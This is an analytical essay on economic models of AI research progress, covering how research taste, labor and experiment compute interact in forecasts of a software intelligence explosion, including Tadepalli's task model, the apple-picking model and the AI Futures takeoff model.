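How much a lab gains from more candidates depends on how often exceptional ones occur, which is determined by the tail of the distribution. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution because its tail is thin. A lognormal distribution has a thicker tail, and a power law has a thicker one still. If the power law's exponent is 2, for example, the chance that a candidate's value exceeds v falls as 1/v², so a value ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare.

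The next table shows the value of the best candidate when judgment is perfect. The normal column gives this value in standard deviations above the average. The lognormal column gives the typical best value (the geometric mean) as a multiple of the median candidate's value, when the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The power-law column gives the expected best value as a multiple of the average candidate's value.

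| Candidates | Normal | Lognormal | Power law, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 26 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 47 | 89 |

If the candidates' values are normally distributed, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the best value by less than the one before. Under a power law where the best value grows with the square root of the number of candidates, each tenfold increase multiplies the best value by about 3.2, however many candidates there already are.

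These tails have a direct connection to the production functions above. Suppose that the number of ideas a lab generates is proportional to its labor, L, and that it can run K experiments. Each experiment can then be the best of a group of candidates whose size is proportional to L/K. Under a power law with exponent 2, the value of each experiment grows with the square root of L/K. The total value of all K experiments therefore grows with

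K · (L/K)^0.5 = L^0.5 · K^0.5.

This is the Cobb–Douglas function with α = 0.5. For any exponent θ above 1, α is 1/θ. Such a lab has no compute ceiling, even though its chips limit how many experiments it can run, because with more labor it keeps finding better experiments.

If there is an upper limit to how much we can learn from one experiment, the compute ceiling returns, because even unlimited labor can only raise every experiment to that limit. Normally distributed values have no upper limit, but in practice they behave as if they did. Going from 1,000 candidates per experiment to a million raises the expected maximum by only 50%. The shape of the distribution's upper tail therefore largely determines how well labor can substitute for compute, which is what σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures.

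The power-law result holds only if researchers can recognize exceptional ideas. If they misjudge every idea by a random factor independent of its value, the square-root rule still holds, but the gain is smaller at every n. A larger pool helps much less if they cannot tell a brilliant idea from a good one.

Economists have studied tails as a possible source of long-run growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) reviews two such models. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, researchers draw ideas from a thick-tailed power law, and the best available technology improves exponentially if they draw them fast enough. Charles Jones showed in 2021 that exponential growth is possible even with thin tails if the number of ideas to consider grows combinatorially, as it does when researchers combine existing ideas in new ways. Agrawal and colleagues object that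 Jones's model requires someone to evaluate this vast number of possibilities. When tests are costly, researchers need a way to decide which ones to run first.

### Ranking what to test

Agrawal and colleagues model research as a search through a ranked list of designs. A predictor, which could be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system, estimates each design's chance of success, and the researcher tests the most promising designs first. The search ends with the first success, or when the expected value of the next test is less than its cost.

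Suppose a success is worth 1 and a test costs 0.05, so designs with less than a 5% chance of success aren't worth testing. A weak predictor finds ten designs with a 10% chance each and puts the rest below 5%. Testing the ten until one succeeds gives a 65% chance of success and takes 6.5 tests on average. A stronger predictor finds five designs with a 30% chance each and puts the rest below 5%. Testing those gives an 83% chance of success and takes 2.8 tests on average. The average number of tests per success falls from 10 to 3.3, so each test chosen with the stronger predictor yields about as many successes as three chosen with the weaker one.

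In this example the stronger predictor also halves the number of designs worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues show that a better predictor can lower this number by ruling out designs, or raise it by revealing promising ones that had looked too unlikely to test. Overall they regard prediction and testing as complements, since better hypotheses raise the return on testing capacity. They warn that AI may not deliver the expected gains without large investments in that capacity.

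The order of tests also matters. The model builds on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who found in 1979 that a searcher should start with the riskier of two otherwise equally good options. For example, a 10% chance of a gain of 10 and a 50% chance of a gain of 2 have the same expected value, but if the first option succeeds, the searcher can stop early with a much larger gain. A researcher with good taste will therefore sometimes start with an experiment that is less likely to work.

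Testing designs one at a time saves tests, because the search can stop at the first success. With the weak predictor above, a researcher who tested all ten designs at once would use ten tests every time instead of an average of 6.5. But testing one at a time takes longer. Agrawal and colleagues find that researchers with slow tests may do better to run them in parallel, while sequential testing suits faster tests. Small proxy experiments may therefore save compute in two ways, since each uses little compute and finishes soon enough to guide the next choice.

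### Judgment against brute force in drug discovery

In the pharmaceutical industry, higher throughput without better judgment did not make new drugs cheaper to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, even though research tools became vastly more productive over much of that period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

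To explain the contrast, Scannell and Bosley built a model much like the correlation example above. Each candidate drug has a score from a screening test, such as a trial in cells or animals, and a true outcome in patients. The two are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity. A company screens many candidates and takes forward those that score above a threshold. With higher throughput, it can set a higher threshold. Success is the share of chosen candidates that work in patients.

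Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many candidates. Many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or undetectable, but few would say that of a tenfold increase in throughput. Scannell and Bosley also found that throughput and validity reinforce each other, so when the correlation is very low, even screening thousands of times as many candidates achieves almost nothing.

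The simple formula r · M(n) gives a similar pattern. With 1,000 candidates, raising r by 0.1 adds 0.32 to the expected gain. Increasing the number of candidates tenfold adds 0.18 when r is 0.3 and 0.37 when r is 0.6. The tenfold increase adds more than the 0.1 rise in r only when r is above about 0.53.

Adding more tests does not easily make up for a poor one. In one set of simulations, candidates passed a test if they scored in the top tenth, and counted as true successes if their true quality was in the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with true quality required 14 candidates for every success it found. Two successive tests with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. Four tests with correlations of 0.3 required about 739, and about half of the candidates that passed all four were failures.

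Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry has been using up its best screening tests. Once a test that predicts well has led to good treatments, there is less reason to keep working on that disease, so research moves to diseases whose tests predict poorly. In their model, a modest fall in average validity could cancel out enormous gains in throughput, but this doesn't establish that validity fell. Hardly anyone can measure validity, because companies cannot give thousands of untested molecules to patients to see how well each test predicts the results.

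AI labs can test a sample of ideas in both small and large training runs and calculate the correlation, r, between the results, although the large runs are expensive. They could also measure r for researchers or AI models by asking them to predict results in advance.

### Taste goes stale

Researchers mostly learn judgment by running experiments. Some habits, such as curiosity and careful planning, carry over between fields, but a sense of which experiments will be informative is specific to a subject. An expert chemist, for example, has little idea which change to a language model to try first. People can learn some of this from textbooks, research logs and interviews with experts, though usually less than they learn from direct experience.

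This makes taste a stock, like capital, that a lab builds up and that also wears out. As AI research advances, rules of thumb from models of a few years ago may no longer hold for new ones. A simple equation for the stock is

dq/dt = g · E − d · q,

where E is the number of experiments per month, g is how much judgment improves with each one, and d is the share of existing judgment that goes out of date each month. If E, g and d stay constant, q settles at g · E / d.

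Under this equation, a lab's yield on compute depends on the compute it has already used. If it runs twice as many experiments every month, q eventually doubles too, and the lab learns four times as much. This probably overstates the gain, since the lab is likely to learn less about how to choose experiments from later ones than from earlier ones. Still, a lab with little compute can run fewer experiments and has less experience to help it choose them.

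An experiment can be worth running just for what it teaches about future choices. Agrawal and colleagues describe researchers who test designs less likely to succeed in order to improve the predictor. These researchers might pick the designs whose outcomes are most uncertain, or designs from a region where data is sparse. Such tests lower the yield of compute at first but raise it later.

The equation also implies that fast progress tends to slow itself. In a software intelligence explosion, the frontier accelerates while the stock of chips stays fixed. If judgment goes out of date ten times as quickly and a lab learns no faster, q falls to a tenth of its former level.

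AI systems have some advantages as researchers that could offset this. Copies of a model can pool what they learn from every experiment in a lab, whereas human researchers pass on only part of their experience. AI systems can also spend much longer thinking about each choice, although the benefit of more thought probably shrinks quickly without new results. Training them on a lab's existing records could greatly improve their judgment at first, but the benefit would fade as research moved beyond what those records cover. With a fixed stock of chips, they could not run many more experiments, so they would have to learn more from each new one to keep q from falling.

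## Models that count a better researcher as more labor

Most economic models of research measure labor in efficiency units, where one unit is the output of a standard researcher. A researcher who is twice as good supplies two units. A team's labor is the sum over its members, and the pace of progress depends on that total, regardless of who supplies it. A lab with 100 standard researchers and ten who are five times as good has 150 units, the same as a lab with 150 standard researchers. As Tadepalli points out, Charles Jones's 1995 growth model works this way.

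Labor is the only research input in Jones's equation, so a quality term can only apply to labor. Once a modeler adds experiment compute, quality could multiply either labor or the yield of that compute. A modeler who keeps measuring labor in efficiency units gets F(qL, K), the labor reading, perhaps without having considered the alternative.

Counting a better researcher as more labor is convenient, partly because outsiders can count a lab's staff much more easily than they can judge its taste. Wages give a rough measure of quality, since an employer who pays one researcher twice as much as another presumably expects about twice the output. A single unit of labor also lets a modeler count people and AI systems together, even when the AI systems think faster or slower than people.

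### Better software as a larger workforce

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers provide enough progress to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Their total time never exceeds eight months, so taken literally the model reaches infinite efficiency by then.

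Every AI researcher in the toy model is equally good. To include quality, Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it increases AI's cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. The conversion also works for AI systems that are worse than people. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies count as a few thousand experts.

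Eth and Davidson summarize the feedback loop in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden use the same measure in a 2025 follow-up, and Tadepalli lists their central estimate as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Converting researcher quality into extra copies works well for small improvements. For large ones, whether it works depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. Suppose better judgment raises the pace of progress by 50%, then by another 50%, and so on. The table shows how much labor would produce the same pace, with α = 0.5 and experiment compute held at today's level.

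| Pace of progress, relative to today | Equivalent labor if ρ = 0 | Equivalent labor if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 2.3 times | 5.1 times | 7.5 times |
| 3.4 times | 11 times | 40 times |
| 5.1 times | 26 times | 2,300 times |
| 7.6 times | 58 times | no amount is enough |

With ρ = 0, every step multiplies the equivalent labor by 2.25, so a modeler can work out how many extra researchers a small gain in judgment is worth and apply the same rate to larger gains. With ρ = −0.4, each step takes a larger multiple of labor than the last, and no amount of labor can match the fifth step because even unlimited labor only raises the pace 5.7-fold. A modeler who converts quality into copies and then applies a function with a ceiling has therefore assumed that better judgment cannot raise the pace above that ceiling.

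### More work from each token

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, restates better judgment as more useful work per token, the short piece of text that a language model generates in one step. In the appendix *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*, Greenblatt estimates that a new model multiplies AI labor by

(cost reduction)^0.7 · (speed increase)^0.3 · (productivity multiplier).

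The productivity multiplier is the gain in work per token. The exponents come from a penalty for working in parallel. Copies duplicate some of each other's work, so labor grows only as the number of copies to the power 0.7. Halving the cost of tokens lets the same chips run twice as many copies, which increases labor 1.6-fold. Doubling the speed of each copy at the same cost per token leaves room for half as many copies, so labor grows by a factor of 2 · 0.5^0.7, or about 1.2. Doubling the work per token doubles labor, and getting the same gain by running more copies would take about 2.7 times as many.

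Greenblatt estimates that AI labor grows roughly in proportion to algorithmic efficiency if work per token doesn't improve. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that taste, by which it means how much a researcher learns per experiment, could add much more. The best human researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains and experience, so AI systems seem to have plenty of room to improve. A researcher with enough taste could learn everything necessary from experiments that others have already run.

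Greenblatt replies that this means higher productivity per token, and accepts that taste might offer higher returns than cheaper copies. Greenblatt's best guess had been that labor scales with algorithmic efficiency to the power of 1. The reply raises that exponent to about 1.3, though Greenblatt has no strong view on how much taste contributes. A comment in *All of deep's Comments + Replies* puts the exponent at about 2.

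In the original claim, taste multiplies the yield of experiment compute. The restatement has it multiply labor instead, so taste no longer raises the ceiling that compute sets on the pace of progress. Suppose algorithms become 100 times as efficient, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. The pace of progress then rises 3.9-fold with an exponent of 1, 4.5-fold with 1.3 and 5.3-fold with 2, and it cannot rise more than 5.7-fold with any exponent.

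Greenblatt's appendix also considers whether AI researchers would have enough compute. If a lab uses 20% of its compute to run them, each researcher has only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking, and its share of experiment compute shrinks as the number of copies grows. Better algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need at the same rate, but probably not for experiments that train a model from scratch. Greenblatt adds that this is not a concern to the extent that AI systems become smarter rather than more numerous.

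Under the labor reading, however, the concern would apply just as much to smarter systems, since doubling q has the same effect as doubling L. Greenblatt's exception for smarter systems makes most sense under the compute-yield reading, in which they need less experiment compute to make the same progress.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt treats quality separately from the number of copies. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an ability gain of about 1.2 standard deviations within the profession. Greenblatt also observes that the best research scientist at an AI company is much better than the median one at using compute for experiments.

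### Tasks that more people cannot do

Tadepalli objects to efficiency units, arguing that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford. Accounting for diminishing returns from duplicated work does not resolve the objection, because it only increases the number of students required, and adding students does not help with a task that none of them can do.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) similarly separates the share of research tasks that AI performs from its productivity at them, and adds the strength of bottlenecks as a third factor.

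In Tadepalli's model, the output of task i is

- n_i + ν · k_i if AI can do the task
- n_i if only people can do it,

where n_i is the number of people working on the task, k_i is the compute that runs AI researchers on it, and ν is efficiency. Total research effort, R, combines the tasks with a CES function:

R = (average of r_i^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where r_i is the output of task i. Here σ measures how well one task can replace another. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. The lab divides its people and chips among the tasks to make R as large as possible.

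Both kinds of improvement depend on the level of AI technology, A. The share of tasks that only people can do is h = A^(−μ), and efficiency is ν = c · A^η, where c is a constant. The exponent μ sets how quickly better technology expands capability, and η sets how quickly it raises efficiency.

The next table uses Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 and shows R for several combinations, as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone. AI labor is efficiency times the compute that runs AI researchers, measured relative to the human workforce.

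| Tasks that need people | AI labor 10 times human labor | AI labor 1,000 times human labor | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 11 | 207 | 370 |
| 1% | 11 | 959 | 130,000 |

If half the tasks need people, a hundredfold increase in AI labor barely helps. If AI labor is only ten times human labor, reducing the human share from 10% to 1% doesn't help, because the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Total effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labor.

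### Two conditions for an explosion

A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. As A rises, AI labor grows in proportion to A^η, while the limit set by human-only tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort eventually follows whichever grows more slowly, and it has to outrun the rate at which ideas get harder to find, β. With λ for duplicated work, the two conditions are

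- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1−σ)β.

Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, much like Eth and Davidson's r. Capability returns measure how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of headcount at leading labs. Pooled estimates of algorithmic progress imply that efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, while headcount doubled about 1.24 times a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely enough for an explosion. This figure depends on treating headcount as labor. If rapid hiring had lowered average researcher quality by 10% a year, effective labor would have grown more slowly and the ratio would be 1.22.

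Capability is harder to measure because no one has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 50% of the time. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli then fits a power law to the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much more work a longer horizon automates. Under this fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. But the fit relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours, and research projects can last months.

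Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. The pooled estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

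The model leaves out experiment compute, so none of these results tests the compute ceiling. R is a better measure of labor, and a full model would use it as the labor input to the CES function, F(R, K). When both conditions hold, R grows without limit, but F(R, K) still levels off at the compute ceiling if labor and experiment compute are complements. The 49% is therefore the share of simulations in which research labor could explode if experiment compute never ran short.

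Experiment compute has one indirect role, in Tadepalli's range for the growth of research inputs. The top of that range includes experiment compute as an input alongside staff. Using that figure with the central estimate of efficiency progress lowers efficiency returns to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

Tadepalli's treatment of quality also limits how much research taste can contribute. Tadepalli rejects trading quality for quantity across research as a whole, but the model allows it within each task, where doing the task better counts the same as doing it more cheaply. If an AI system became infinitely good at a tenth of research tasks, including the choice of experiments, and people did the rest, total research effort would rise by at most 31% with σ = 0.61, because the other tasks would limit it. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman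 research taste.

### Why repeated runs may not add up

A weaker researcher might also make quick progress at first and then run out of ideas within reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple. An AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own, is cheaper but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

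b · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−b) · e^(−r_H·x_H),

where b is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find unpicked apples.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds those five times as fast as people do for the same money, so b = 0.4, r_H = 1 and r_A = 5. One unit of spending on the agent leaves 60.3% of the apples, and people would need about half a unit to get as far. A second identical run leaves 60.0%, so it finds less than a hundredth as many apples as the first. Another half unit spent on people would leave 37%.

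Models that count AI systems as extra researchers predict lasting acceleration because more copies keep finding more ideas. In the apple-picking model, each new agent instead produces a jump in progress, after which people advance at their old proportional rate until a more capable agent arrives. Agents can still cause explosive progress on their own if the ideas they find extend their reach enough to expose an even larger supply.

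Cunningham and Shetty also fit their model into Jones's equation by defining the quality of software as

A = (ln(1 / share of apples left))^(1/β).

For people, this reproduces the usual law, in which 1% more cumulative effort always raises A by the same percentage. For agents working alone, A can never exceed (ln(1/(1−b)))^(1/β), however many runs a lab pays for. Cunningham and Shetty assume that progress depends only on thinking, so a more capable agent would raise this limit, but more chips for experiments would not. An outside observer could still mistake the limit for a compute ceiling.

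Some of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By spring 2026, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training recipe and found about 20 that helped, which together produced an 11% improvement. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking.

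METR (2026) used the same contest to estimate the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. After preliminary agent runs costing more than $10,000, METR estimated that budget at between zero and $3,000. Results like these fit the apple-picking model, but they measure what particular agents could achieve at one time, and the model implies that later agents will achieve more.

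### Objections about labor and objections about experiments

Even if experiments were free, Tadepalli's students still could not do Radford's work, and in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking example, an agent limited to shallow ideas would still run out of them. These objections show that labor is not uniform, but they don't show that better researchers get more from each chip. A modeler could answer both with a more detailed measure of labor, without changing the compute ceiling.

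Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar objection. If there is a limit to how well researchers can work in parallel, an explosion also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit. This weakens the case for counting copies, but it concerns the amount of labor, not the yield of experiments.

Cunningham and Shetty come closer to the compute-yield reading when they discuss pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, because they treat judgment as valuable where experiments are scarce. They suspect that agents will find pre-training relatively hard to improve, since testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive, so progress may require deep human thought.

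In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all with the employee's skills and 30 times human speed, for 900 times as much labor. Two conclusions were that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck, and that the extra labor could still get significantly more insight from limited compute through better experimental design, research directions and choice of projects. Since the copies were no more skilled than the people they replaced, this suggests that labor can substitute for compute better than a very negative ρ implies, but it doesn't show how much more a better researcher would add.

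*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) explains that how much judgment can help when tests are scarce depends on the problem. If every possible design is an independent random draw, a researcher can't use past results to predict how the next design will perform, so AI cannot help and the number of tests limits progress. AI could help a great deal if the designs share an underlying structure. The view that better researchers multiply the yield of experiment compute therefore holds only if AI research contains patterns that a good researcher can learn from past experiments and use to choose new ones.

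## Models in which better judgment multiplies the value of experiments

The AI Futures Project has published two forecasts that treat research taste as a separate multiplier rather than a kind of labor. The first, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how long the company would take to do this once AI systems could do all of its coding. In December 2025, the group replaced the forecast with a more detailed model that keeps its central idea about taste.

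### Speed and selection in the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, while implementation includes coding, running and monitoring experiments. They expect AI to automate implementation first, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. Their forecast has four milestones, each with its own progress multiplier.

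| Milestone | Ability of the AI system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder, but is much faster and cheaper | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
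| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still decide what to try. Much of the fivefold gain comes from using chips better, which teams do through extra coding labor rather than better judgment. They can give all the chips to the most important project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), look for smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5).

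For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with speed. If everyone at a company works 30 times as fast with the same chips, each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. Extrapolating from informal surveys, they estimate that progress per working hour would fall to about 22% of its usual rate. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so a 30-fold speedup counts as a 7-fold one. This is the same as multiplying labor by 30, because in a function with constant returns

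F(30L, K) = 30 · F(L, K/30).

Running 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by another factor of 3, so 900 times the labor yields about 21 times the progress. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies that by 2.5, and the lack of diversity among copies of one AI system cuts the total roughly in half. The result is 26, rounded to 25.

The next step, from 25 to 250, comes entirely from better judgment. In a small survey of researchers at leading labs, the median answer was that a company that selected experiments as well as the best researchers do would progress 3.25 times as fast as one that selected them as well as the median researcher. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, which makes progress about 10 times as fast (3.25 × 3.25). Kokotajlo and Lifland do not discount this gain for scarce compute.

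### What the rule for better experiments assumes

Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this treatment against an argument from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only some of its steps get faster. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. They answer that choosing better experiments avoids this limit. To the extent that a lab can "select Nx more valuable experiments this multiplies the progress multiplier Nx", whatever happens in the rest of the research process.

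In these models, progress equals the number of experiments times their average value. Coders and chips determine the number, and judgment determines the value. Because a badly chosen experiment wastes coders' time as well as compute, there is reason to treat quality as a neutral multiplier on both instead of applying it to compute alone.

For the rule to hold exactly, the more valuable experiments must need no more labor or compute than the ones they replace, and there must be enough of them. The second assumption is the weaker one. Suppose the values of a lab's ideas are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm, and its researchers can rank them perfectly. The average test is then worth 9.2 times a randomly chosen one if the lab can test only 1% of its ideas, 3.9 times if it can test 10%, and 1.7 times if it can test half. The value of good judgment therefore depends on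 what share of its ideas the lab can test. In an intelligence explosion with fixed chips and a huge AI workforce, ideas would probably outnumber tests by even more than they do today, which favors Kokotajlo and Lifland's view.

The rule also assumes that a gain in judgment is worth as much to a lab with 900 times today's labor as to a present-day lab. The survey figure of 3.25 describes companies with roughly today's mix of people and chips. All three readings can reproduce that figure at that mix, but their results diverge as labor grows. The table shows what two jumps would be worth with 900 times today's labor, using α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155, the value in the group's later model.

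| Reading | Gain from two jumps | Progress multiplier, starting from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor reading | 2.7-fold | 68 |
| Neutral multiplier | 10.6-fold | 264 |
| Compute-yield reading | 31-fold | 774 |

The AI 2027 forecast takes a middle position on this question. Someone who thinks researcher quality works like extra labor would find its figure of 250 much too high, while someone who thinks it works like extra chips would find the figure too low.

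Elsewhere Kokotajlo and Lifland write that tenfold better taste means making the same progress with a tenth of the resources for experiments. This matches the neutral multiplier if "resources" covers both coders and chips. If it covers only chips, it matches the compute-yield reading, and a tenfold neutral multiplier would be worth more than the gain they describe.

The forecasters' first attempt to estimate the superhuman researcher's multiplier gives a reason to be careful about multiplying separate gains. They listed every way such a system could help, including better taste from having more researchers (2 to 8 times) and from having better ones (1.5 to 5 times). The product was 417, which they considered too high, so they relied on their other methods. If the separate gains overlap at that milestone, they may overlap at later ones too. The forecast does include a discount for the last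 milestone, where it multiplies progress by 8 rather than the 18 that 1.25 further tenfold jumps would give.

### The AI Futures Model step by step

The December 2025 replacement is the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025). Kokotajlo and colleagues expect any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better research taste. Davidson and Houlden had converted all AI improvements into extra parallel workers, but Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the quality of taste a much more natural unit.

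The first step is coding labor. Research includes many kinds of coding tasks, and AI can do a larger share of them as effective compute rises. As in Tadepalli's model, human and AI output add up within each task, and a CES function combines the tasks. Here the tasks are all coding, and ρ is −2, so σ is one third.

The second step penalizes parallel work by raising total coding labor, L, to a power of about 0.5, so 100 times as many coders are equivalent to the original team working ten times as fast.

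The third step combines coding labor with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, X. With α again as the weight on labor, the formula is

X = (α(L^0.5)^ρ + (1−α)(K^0.65)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The median value of ρ is −0.155, so labor and compute are mild complements (σ ≈ 0.87). Compute also has diminishing returns because of the exponent on K, so even with unlimited labor, doubling the chips multiplies throughput by only 1.57.

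The fourth step brings in taste, T:

research effort = T · X.

The last step converts research effort into software progress using the equation for dA/dt. Here λ = 1 because the model has already applied its penalties to labor and compute. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both AI coding and AI taste, and the cycle repeats.

T multiplies the whole of experiment throughput, so it is a neutral multiplier, not one that applies only to the yield of compute.

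In a plain CES function, doubling both labor and compute would match a doubling of taste. With exponents of 0.5 on coding labor and 0.65 on experiment compute, matching it takes four times the labor and 2.9 times the compute. Matching a 3.7-fold gain in taste would take almost 14 times the labor and 7.5 times the compute. Taste is the only one of the three inputs without diminishing returns.

The model's throughput formula gets its parameters from estimates for concrete situations, such as how much slower research would be with a tenth of the compute, or how fast it would be with unlimited coding labor. The second estimate is the compute ceiling, and it is extremely uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

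The next table assumes a ceiling of about 20, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which implies an α of 0.37. With these values, cutting compute to a tenth lowers throughput to 37%, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for AI 2027. The table shows research effort relative to a lab with today's inputs and a taste of 1. The last column shows the effect of counting the same 3.7-fold advantage as extra coding labor instead.

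| Coding labor, relative to today | Taste of 1 | Taste of 3.7 | 3.7 times the labor instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 2.1 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 14 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 | 22 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 73 | 20 |

A lab at today's level of labor gains almost as much from a taste of 3.7 as from 10,000 times as many coders. This contrast comes mostly from the model's structure. The parallel penalty and the CES function both reduce labor's effect on research effort, whereas taste enters the model after both have been applied.

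In the AI Futures Model, taste (T) also does not depend on how many people or AI systems choose the experiments. Extra labor can write code, but it cannot raise T by proposing more candidates or debating each choice for longer. The earlier AI 2027 forecast listed gains in taste from quantity and from quality separately. If extra labor does improve the choice of experiments, as in the example of choosing the best of many candidates, the AI Futures Model understates what labor can do.

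The model also assumes fixed shares of compute for training, experiments and automated coders. A reader asked why it doesn't assume that labs choose the best split. One of the developers replied that it was unclear what "best" should mean when a lab also has to decide when to stop experimenting and start training, and that optimizing the split could make the equations harder to solve. Because taste is a neutral multiplier, better taste is no reason to change the split between coders and experiments, but a real lab would probably want to change it as AI coders become more efficient.

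### How the model sets taste

In the model, human research taste follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. In the December version, the group used a small survey to set taste at 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The model places AI systems on the same scale. An AI's position, in standard deviations above the human median, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Converting standard deviations back into taste makes taste a power of effective compute. To choose the slope, Kokotajlo and colleagues looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures.

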